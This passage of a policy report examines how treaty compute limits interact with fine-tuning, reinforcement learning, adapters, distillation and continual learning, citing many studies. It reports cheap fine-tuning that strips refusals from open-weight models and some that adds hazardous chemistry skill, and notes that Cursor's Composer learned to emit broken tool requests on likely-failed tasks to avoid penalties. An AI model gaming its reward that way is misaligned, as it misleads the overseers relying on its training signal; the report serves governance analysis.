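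The nightly updates have no natural end. If each night counts as a separate run, the ministry never comes near a limit. If all the nights count together and the service starts in January, it passes 10^22 in late July and reaches the post-training cap of 10^23 in its sixth year, even though it uses the same amount of computation each night. A smaller service that learned from ten million tokens a day would need 57 years to reach 10^22. Keeping a running total catches developers who spread a large training run over many nights, but it also penalises services that have simply been running for a long time. A yearly allowance, with a separate ceiling on the lifetime total, might suit this kind of learning better.

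### From limits to chips and days

To turn a limit into time, divide it by the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed,

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which gives the same number of operations per second. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak speed, the job takes 18 days.

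| Limit | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% | 1,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 29 days |

Forty per cent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption for well-run pretraining. DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have slower links between them. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated above is about 35 per cent of what those chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak. At that pace, the recipient's 1,000 chips would need 111 days to repeat the run.

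The draft's limits work well with its 16-chip ceiling on unmonitored clusters, because a forbidden run on that few chips takes years. They protect much less once a supplier has delivered 1,000 chips. The recipient could pass the lowest limit overnight and the post-training cap in about three days, so monthly inspections would come too late.

For DeepSeek-V3, the European one-third criterion is ten times that cap. It comes to 10^24 FLOP, enough for full training on 4.5 trillion more tokens, which would take the fleet a month. Training up to the cap would cover 450 billion more tokens and take three days.

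### Fine-tuning runs in practice

Most published fine-tuning runs on small models use far less than 10^22 FLOP. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model in mathematics by fine-tuning it on worked solutions and then running 50 steps of RL. This took 3.63 × 10^19 FLOP in total by their estimate, compared with 6.65 and 8.76 × 10^19 for two rival methods that mix imitation with RL. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilization would finish the smallest of these runs in less than two hours, although the RL part would probably be slower than this assumes.

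Some fine-tuning uses much more computation. Before the RL experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model on 32 billion tokens of reasoning. By the formula, this took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventh of the lowest limit.

DeepSeek went well over the cap when it changed how its model handles long inputs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a main stage of continued pretraining on 943.7 billion tokens. With 37 billion active weights, this stage took at least 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the true figure is higher because the training texts were 128,000 tokens long. If the original model predated the treaty, this stage would count as post-training and be illegal.

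### Why large RL runs are hard to place

Khatri and colleagues used settings close to those in the worked example. Each step of a standard run had 768 attempts of at most 16,384 tokens each, including the problem, and 1,000 steps took roughly 1,500 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the formula would give only 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Estimating from chip-hours gives a much higher figure. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 1,500 hours at 40 per cent of peak would be 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly seven times the result from the formula. The chips must have been working at 6 per cent of their peak or less. Of the 80 chips in a run, 16 did the training and 64 only generated attempts, which is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved and makes up just a quarter of the arithmetic in the 8P formula.

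The largest run in the study took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GB200 hours. At 6 per cent of peak, that is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which needs approval but is within the post-training cap. At 40 per cent, it is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the cap. A recipient and a supplier could therefore agree on every hour in the log and still disagree about whether the run was legal. They would also need token counts, and somebody would have to check them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, so none of them offers a model for checking them.

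DeepSeek's own RL runs raise the same difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 H800 hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining. That would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the cap, if the chips did as much computation per hour as in DeepSeek's pretraining, but about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, under the cap, if they ran at 6 per cent of their peak speed.

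Post-training also takes a growing share of the total. DeepSeek-V3's took only 5,000 chip-hours in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of its pretraining. That figure somewhat understates the computation involved, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from the R1 series, and 5,000 hours can't include the RL that produced those models. A year later, the post-training budget for *DeepSeek-V3.2* exceeded 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. At the same FLOP per chip-hour as in pretraining, a tenth is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the cap. But DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their output to train the final model. If it had split the budget evenly among six specialists and the final model, each run would have stayed under 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

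Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI's RL computation grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI's grew similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A cap of 10^23 would allow most published RL on small models but prevent this kind of growth on large ones.

### The same FLOP, a different model

These totals are not enough to predict how capable a model will be. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. For example, Limozin and colleagues found a bug that made a widely used training library discard most of the gradients it had just computed. The chips did the same forward and backward passes on the same data with or without the bug. After the researchers fixed it and a smaller bug, the fine-tuned model's average test score rose from 48.3 to 54.0.

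The starting model matters too. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed their eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL computation. DeepSeek's 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP of continued pretraining produced a model that scored about the same as its predecessor, because the purpose was to reduce the computation needed to process long inputs. The post-training cap would have blocked that training, but it would have allowed the mathematics training by Limozin and colleagues without requiring a report. Their training improved the model's mathematics with less than a five-thousandth of the computation DeepSeek used.

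## Experiments on what small amounts of training can achieve

The mathematics training by Limozin and colleagues shows that a run far below the lowest treaty limit can raise a model's scores. Whether a supplier can safely permit such runs depends on where the improvement comes from. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability, and a little extra training only changes how the model uses it, the supplier has little to fear from the ministry's adapter. But a small run might also take a strong published model past a danger line, and a limit in FLOP would permit that run.

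Researchers have tested what small amounts of training can achieve using adapters, reinforcement learning, distillation and deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Most of the experiments are on mathematics, because a program can mark the answers, and use models with at most a few tens of billions of weights. A supplier worries about other subjects and larger models, to which the results may not apply.

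### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

A contract could permit adapters and forbid full fine-tuning, on the theory that a small addition can teach a model only a little. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, using Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of width 16, 64 and 256, training the model on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on questions with answers. The instruction-tuning data contained about 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, and they went through it up to 16 times.

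The adapters did worse than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and the widest adapter solved 22.4 per cent. Full fine-tuning had reached 21.8 per cent after 4 billion tokens, so the adapter needed about five times as much text to reach a similar score. In mathematics, the best scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, were 29.3 per cent for full fine-tuning and 20.3 per cent for an adapter.

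Instruction tuning closed most of the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. The widest adapter scored 49.8 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 49.7 for full fine-tuning, though an adapter of width 16 scored only 35.8 after four passes through the data.

The instruction-tuning runs also produced a better model with less computation. Eight passes through the programming questions took about 3 per cent of the computation of the 20-billion-token run, yet full fine-tuning on them gave nearly twice the HumanEval score. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the questions resemble the test. GPT-4, a far stronger model than Llama-2-7B, had also helped to write the questions.

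Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, attributed the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning to capacity. They varied adapter width from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and measured the loss during training. Wide adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve. Narrow adapters eventually departed from that curve, and the narrowest did so soonest. The match also depended on putting adapters in every layer, and it weakened when training used very large batches. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports the same match on a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on small datasets.

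The ministry can use the capacity argument to estimate roughly how large an adapter it needs. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and that memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token. The ministry's billion tokens would therefore take about a billion bits. An adapter of width 8 on every layer of an eight-billion-weight model has about 22 million weights and can store 44 million bits. One of width 256 has 700 million weights and can store 1.4 billion bits.

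The ministry doesn't need its model to memorise newspapers, which lowers the requirement, but text in a language the model knows badly carries more than one bit of surprise per token, which raises it. Teaching a language is probably closer to continued pretraining than to instruction tuning, so a contract that permitted only narrow adapters would make the ministry's harmless project harder.

Adapters do tend to preserve more of what a model already knows, which matters to the ministry because a school could not use a model that learned case endings but lost its common sense. After the Python training, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5 per cent on three tests of common sense and school science, and the model with the widest adapter averaged 61.7. In mathematics the two were almost level. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters usually forget less even when both methods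 have learned the new task equally well, although adapters trained with very large steps can forget more.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Reinforcement learning works with far smaller adapters. In the experiments by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an adapter of width 1 did as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They used Llama-3.1-8B because the Qwen models had been pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it hard to see what reinforcement learning contributes. A larger experiment with an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model gave a similar result, including on competition problems outside the training set. Models trained either way learned to write longer reasoning, check their work and backtrack from mistakes.

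Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab explain this by counting information. When a model learns to imitate a text, every token provides information. In this kind of RL, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but the only outside information is whether the answer was right, which is at most about one bit. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, and even the width-1 adapter had 3 million weights to store them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, which makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab predict that a narrow adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

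Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. An ordinary adapter on an eight-billion-weight model has at least about 3 million weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes random patterns of change to the model's matrices and trains only how strongly to apply each pattern. Many layers share the same strength settings, so the number of trained values can fall to one.

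On GSM8K, training 13 numbers with RL raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 numbers took it to 95. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83 and 84 per cent with the same numbers of trained values. Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests:

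| Trained numbers | Average score, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers were enough for about two-thirds of the improvement.

Part of the rise from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K after training 13 numbers probably comes from how the model presents its answers rather than from new mathematical knowledge. The untrained model scored 76 per cent in one evaluation and 88.2 in another that Morris and colleagues quote, so the set-up of the test seems able to move the score by 12 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed its style, for instance by making it write at greater length. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved.

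*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites a separate study with a similar result, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered half of the performance gap. It also notes that the 13-number result concerns models that had already had instruction tuning. Researchers have begun to try the method outside mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies it to the style of robot-control models, training between a handful and a few hundred values.

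Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 per cent of their best performance, and Morris and colleagues think a handful may be enough for many tasks on models with a trillion weights. A clause that permitted adapters below a certain size would therefore become less restrictive as models grew. The computation needed for training doesn't shrink in proportion to the adapter, but the recipient could do the training elsewhere. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up only 26 bytes, so an engineer could read them and the seed for the random patterns over the telephone to a colleague at the supplied machines.

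### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

If changing so few numbers can reproduce the effect of RL, RL may only draw out abilities the model already has. Researchers have argued about this since DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The paper reported that RL without worked solutions raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

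Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. According to the summary in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with very many. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100. Over 256 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once. RL that raised the success rate per attempt to 60 per cent would greatly improve the single-attempt score, but would raise the 256-attempt score only from 92 to almost 100 per cent. RL also tends to reduce the variety of solutions a model tries, so the model may stop solving a few problems that it used to solve occasionally.

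Lucky guesses complicate the comparison, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning to check that lucky guesses did not explain the result.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025) by training for much longer and on more subjects. After more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, their 1.5-billion-weight model solved some kinds of task that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

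These findings may be consistent with each other. In this kind of RL, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same score. Akgül and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which RL produced genuine gains only on problems at the edge of what the model could already do. A short run would mostly make the model more reliable up to that edge. A long run on problems of graded difficulty could gradually extend the edge, until the model solved problems it could not solve before.

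In their own experiments, Akgül and colleagues studied the kind of RL that small laboratories do. They compared the next tokens chosen by small Qwen models before and after RL on mathematics, given the same preceding text. The two versions' top choices differed at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. In nearly all of those cases, the trained model's choice was among the base model's top five, and on average it ranked just below second. The differences clustered where the base model's probabilities were spread across several tokens.

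They then let the base model write solutions but swapped in the trained model's choice of token wherever the two disagreed. This was bound to reproduce the trained model's accuracy, because with randomness switched off the resulting text is identical to the trained model's. In a more informative second experiment, Akgül and colleagues swapped tokens only where the base model was very uncertain. This also recovered much of the gain, and all of it in one case.

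Changing a small number of tokens can still matter a lot. In a 500-token solution, 1 to 4 per cent is five to 20 tokens, and one early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong. A chess player who changed two moves in every hundred might go from losing tournaments to winning them.

The strongest evidence is a cheap substitute for RL called ReasonMaxxer. It collects 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that the model sometimes gets right, then trains an adapter to favour the choices that led to right answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones. This changes the model's choices mainly at points where it was uncertain. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, ReasonMaxxer cost $25 and raised the average over six mathematics tests from 35.3 to 44.0 per cent. A full RL run costing an estimated $103,000 had reached 43.6. On the seven-billion-weight version, however, a $6,300 RL run scored slightly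 higher than ReasonMaxxer, which cost $5, by 48.5 to 47.2 per cent, and its lead was larger on olympiad problems.

The 2026 work mostly settles the dispute in favour of selection for short RL runs that teach small open models mathematics. The base model already contains the steps, and training makes it choose them more reliably. The experiments don't cover the much larger RL runs at frontier companies, or subjects where answers are hard to mark.

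A contract that banned "reinforcement learning" without defining it would leave room for dispute over whether the ban covered ReasonMaxxer. Its inventors describe the method as free of RL because it collects its attempts once and doesn't generate new ones as the model improves. But it still scores the model's attempts and adjusts weights towards the better ones.

Whether an ability is "new" may matter less to a supplier than whether someone can use it. A model that is right once in 100 attempts is of little use to a person who can't tell which answer is right, and RL could make it useful without adding anything that Yue and colleagues would count as new. If a program can check the answers, the user can generate hundreds of attempts instead of training the model, which an inference-only contract permits by design.

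The scaling experiments by Khatri and colleagues are partly reassuring. Accuracy in their RL runs followed an S-shaped curve, rising with compute and then levelling off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method reduced the compute needed to approach the ceiling, while others raised the ceiling, as did starting from a larger model. A recipient that keeps training the same small model will therefore eventually gain less and less accuracy per FLOP, though it could do better by downloading a stronger model and training that instead.

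### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation can give a model abilities that it would struggle to gain through RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* tested this on two copies of the same 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, one copy solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. The other, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, solved 72.6 per cent. Yue and colleagues also found that distilled models could solve problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts, so their doubts about RL do not extend to distillation.

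The distillation itself took little compute. Even if the examples had averaged 10,000 tokens and the model had gone through them twice, the training would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the lowest treaty limit. DeepSeek had already done the compute-intensive part when it trained R1.

Cheap methods can also build on one another. Akgül and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The model averaged 31.9 per cent on their six tests, and their $4 method raised that to 40.1 per cent. Three RL runs from the same starting point, which cost between $42 and $4,500, had reached between 31.4 and 35.6 per cent.

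How worrying distillation is depends on the teacher model. A recipient that distils a large published model into a small one gets a model that needs less compute to run, but it could already have run the large one. If it instead trains on the outputs of a stronger model whose weights are secret, it may gain an ability that no published model has. A supplier could therefore learn more by asking where the training examples came from than by asking how many FLOP the training used.

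### Fine-tuning for dangerous skills

Suppliers fear that a small amount of training could turn a published model into a capable assistant for a biological or computer attack, and mathematics scores are only an indirect measure of that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people can fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, either to remove their safeguards or to make them better at harmful tasks. Removing safeguards gives users access to abilities the model already has. Improving those abilities requires more, and there is weaker evidence that small training runs can do it.

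OpenAI tried to measure both effects before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with skilled engineers, good RL software and a computing budget of at least $1 million by training the model as such an attacker might. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, $1 million buys between 1 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips run at 6 to 40 per cent of their peak speed. That would put the attacker at or above the treaty's cap on post-training.

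Removing the refusals was easy. The model came to refuse almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

After fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored substantially higher on several biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about level with o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level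 of gpt-oss.

Training a model to attack computers achieved even less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 practice hacking puzzles, and the model's scores on harder puzzles changed by no more than the margin of error. It failed every task in simulated networks unless it had hints. Most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Other methods, including training it to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points.

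Extra attempts could provide some of the improvement that training did not. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching privately for flaws in published code, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

This is good evidence that pretraining and earlier RL supply most of the ability, because a large effort with OpenAI's own tools changed the results so little. But gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL, so more training perhaps had little left to draw out. The base models in Akgül and colleagues' experiments gained much more from much less training. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of training examples and did not try further pretraining on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered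 out. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was assessing.

Later studies have estimated the cost of removing refusals. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in which an expert used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100 to 5 per cent. Under the same assumptions as before, $500 buys at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the lowest treaty limit. The evaluators had found the model's dual-use capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the expert's work probably increased its willingness to answer harmful requests more than its ability to do so.

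Some fine-tuning does seem to add skill. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model and closed about 40 per cent of the gap between it and a stronger unrestricted model on hazardous chemistry tasks. The open model already refused nothing, so removing refusals can't explain the gain. This is the clearest evidence for the view that a modest training run can bring a model closer to a danger line, though most of the gap remained.

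What a model learned in pretraining also affects how much a later run can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that one team filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing skills through fine-tuning as the post-training methods the team tried. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, which for a seven-billion-weight model is only about 10^19 FLOP. It is less clear whether they would resist a thousand times as much.

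Milder filtering may do little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues saw no effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's more recent specialised model, gives a rough comparison at a much higher level of ability. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for security researchers, and it refuses their requests far less often. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The Next Web reports that the specialised model did worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter write-ups. The levels are broad, so a real improvement could fall within one of them, but here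 too the change in willingness is easier to see than any change in skill.

### Why the starting model matters more

General models have since passed the High threshold that the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed under. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. Their weights are secret, but open models are not far behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came within a few months of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so a malicious user would not need to spend the $500.

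The reassuring and alarming views of small training both assume that the base model supplies nearly all the ability. If so, cheap training can release that ability, however dangerous it is. The experiments by Akgül and colleagues support the assumption and, because training cost $5 a model, the conclusion too. A supplier therefore needs to know how capable a model would be after someone had drawn out all of its ability.

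The ministry's eight-billion-weight model is probably not dangerous, and a few days of training on newspapers and schoolbooks won't change that. The gpt-oss result suggests that a supplier can permit small training runs on a model well below the danger threshold, at least if the recipient doesn't train it on examples from a much stronger model.

A ban on training does little good if the model is already above the threshold, because the recipient can misuse it through inference alone. Any fine-tuning the recipient needs would cost a few hundred dollars on rented machines that the supplier doesn't control.

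The effects of small amounts of training are hardest to judge for models slightly below the line. A gain like the one Kaunismaa and colleagues measured could take such a model across, and a supplier could not foresee this from the FLOP count. Before adding a model to a list of permitted models, the supplier could have experts fine-tune it for harmful skills and test the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for such tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do.

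The list would need a safety margin, and nobody knows how wide to make it. The *Singapore Consensus* says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. OpenAI used a specialist team and its best internal training software to attempt such an estimate, and Wallace and colleagues still thought they might have underestimated the maximum. A supplier with fewer resources would have to rely on tests by the model's developer, or allow only models that are several generations old.

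## Systems that learn while they are being used

A list of permitted models protects the supplier only while the chips still run the model that experts tested. Suppose the ministry's model is in service, teachers correct its case endings all day, and the ministry wants the corrections to last. It could save them in a text file, change every weight each night, or do something in between. The wording of a clause against "training" determines which of these it may do.

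### Saving text

With plain prompting, a teacher can paste three corrected sentences into a prompt and the model will imitate them, but the next conversation starts without them. If the system has a text memory, it saves the corrections in a file, and a search program adds the most relevant ones to each new prompt. Engineers call this retrieval.

Software can also improve the saved text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of keeping a model up to date, mostly on an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, only rewrite text. GEPA has a model analyse its mistakes, tries variations of its instructions and keeps those that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of advice, adding and dropping entries as the model gains experience. On chains of three dependent tasks in an email program, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's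 success rate from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback without changing their weights. On one block of 23 tasks with four attempts each, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without a store of lessons and in 22 with one.

Gains made by rewriting a model's instructions can disappear when the instructions are rewritten for another subject. GEPA improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it then optimised the instructions for biology.

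### Saving the model's working state

As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer, and uses them when it writes later tokens. An operator can save these lists, known as the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reread the same text for each question. The cache takes a lot of memory. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens, which is more than an H100 holds.

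*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaced the saved cache with a much smaller one that was trained. The model first generates practice conversations with itself about the text. Gradient descent then adjusts the keys and values in the small cache until the model predicts nearly the same next tokens with this cache as with the full text. The backward pass runs through the model, but the model's weights stay fixed. On long-document tests, the model performed as well with the trained caches as with the full text. The trained caches used 38.6 times less memory, and the chips could serve 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

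One of the tests resembles the ministry's project. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache for an eight-billion-weight Llama model on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and had the model translate from Kalamang into English. With the cache, the model scored 11 points higher on chrF, which measures how closely a translation's characters match a reference, than it did when given the first 130,000 tokens of the book. But it only matched its score when given a well-chosen extract, and writing correct Kalamang would be harder than translating from it.

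### Changing weights while reading

Test-time training changes some of the weights for one task. Before answering, the system takes a few training steps on the input, for instance by hiding parts of the examples and predicting them. It then answers and restores the original weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods, including a version of test-time training called In-place TTT. Because it resets after every input, In-place TTT could not build up knowledge across years of company filings, and its accuracy at predicting share prices never rose clearly above the untrained model's.

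*Titans* (2025), a design by Google researchers, makes such updates part of normal reading. Alongside an attention mechanism that looks only at recent text, the model has a small network that serves as long-term memory. The memory tries to predict each value from its key. The gradient of the squared error shows how surprising the text is, and the memory's weights M change accordingly:

S_new = η × S_old − θ × gradient

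M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

Here θ is the step size, α is the share of the old memory to forget, and η sets how much of the previous update carries over. In the one-weight example from the introduction, the weight was 0.5, the gradient −8 and the step size 0.05. With no previous update and a forgetting share of 10 per cent, the new weight is 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85. *Decision Titan* (2026) explains that the forgetting and carry-over depend on the input, and that the model learns how to set them during its original training.

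*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, presents a model called Hope with several memories that update at different rates. Such a model could keep a detail for a paragraph and a general pattern for much longer.

These designs had weaknesses in 2025. Eyuboglu and colleagues pointed out that developers had to train them from scratch, that nobody had tested them on large models, and that they did worse than ordinary attention at recalling exact details. *Titans Revisited* (2025) had to reconstruct parts of Titans because the original paper came without code.

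### Changing the weights for good

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it, and the software trains an adapter on that list. The model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL also trains the model to write better lists by trying five for each passage and reinforcing the one that produces the best answers.

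| Training material for a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model | Correct answers without the passage, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 |
| The passage and the model's own untrained lists | 39.7 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| SEAL | 47.0 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. After some practice, a small model wrote slightly better material for itself than GPT-4.1 did. In another test, SEAL chose the settings for test-time training on visual puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, all picked because they could be solved with the right settings. A one-billion-weight model solved none of them from examples in the prompt, while SEAL's choices succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time.

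SEAL is not ready to run for a year without supervision. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. SEAL is also slow, since each trial of a list takes 30 to 45 seconds.

Companies have had more success with periodic retraining on user data. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of deploying a model and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is

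0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to stay silent unless p is above a quarter. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Cursor does the same with Composer, a larger model that writes code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In comparisons on live users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned to make broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the software discarded sessions with broken requests instead of penalising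 them. The engineers noticed this and corrected the reward.

### What had reached products by late 2026

Both ends of this range were in commercial use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that several AI companies offered memory features and that Claude wrote summaries for itself during long sessions. Saved caches are also routine, since inference servers manage one for each user. Cursor has its own system, and other companies can buy tools for continual learning. Arize's *8 continual learning tools for AI agents*, a vendor comparison from August 2026, includes some that improve instructions and some that train weights.

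The designs in between, such as trained caches, Titans-style memories and self-written training material, were still mainly research, and their published results come from experimental models. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend found that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still described language models as largely static, because learning new tasks makes them worse at old ones. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects routine weight updates to spread first where the work is valuable and the feedback is clear, as at Cursor.

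### Three definitions tried on each design

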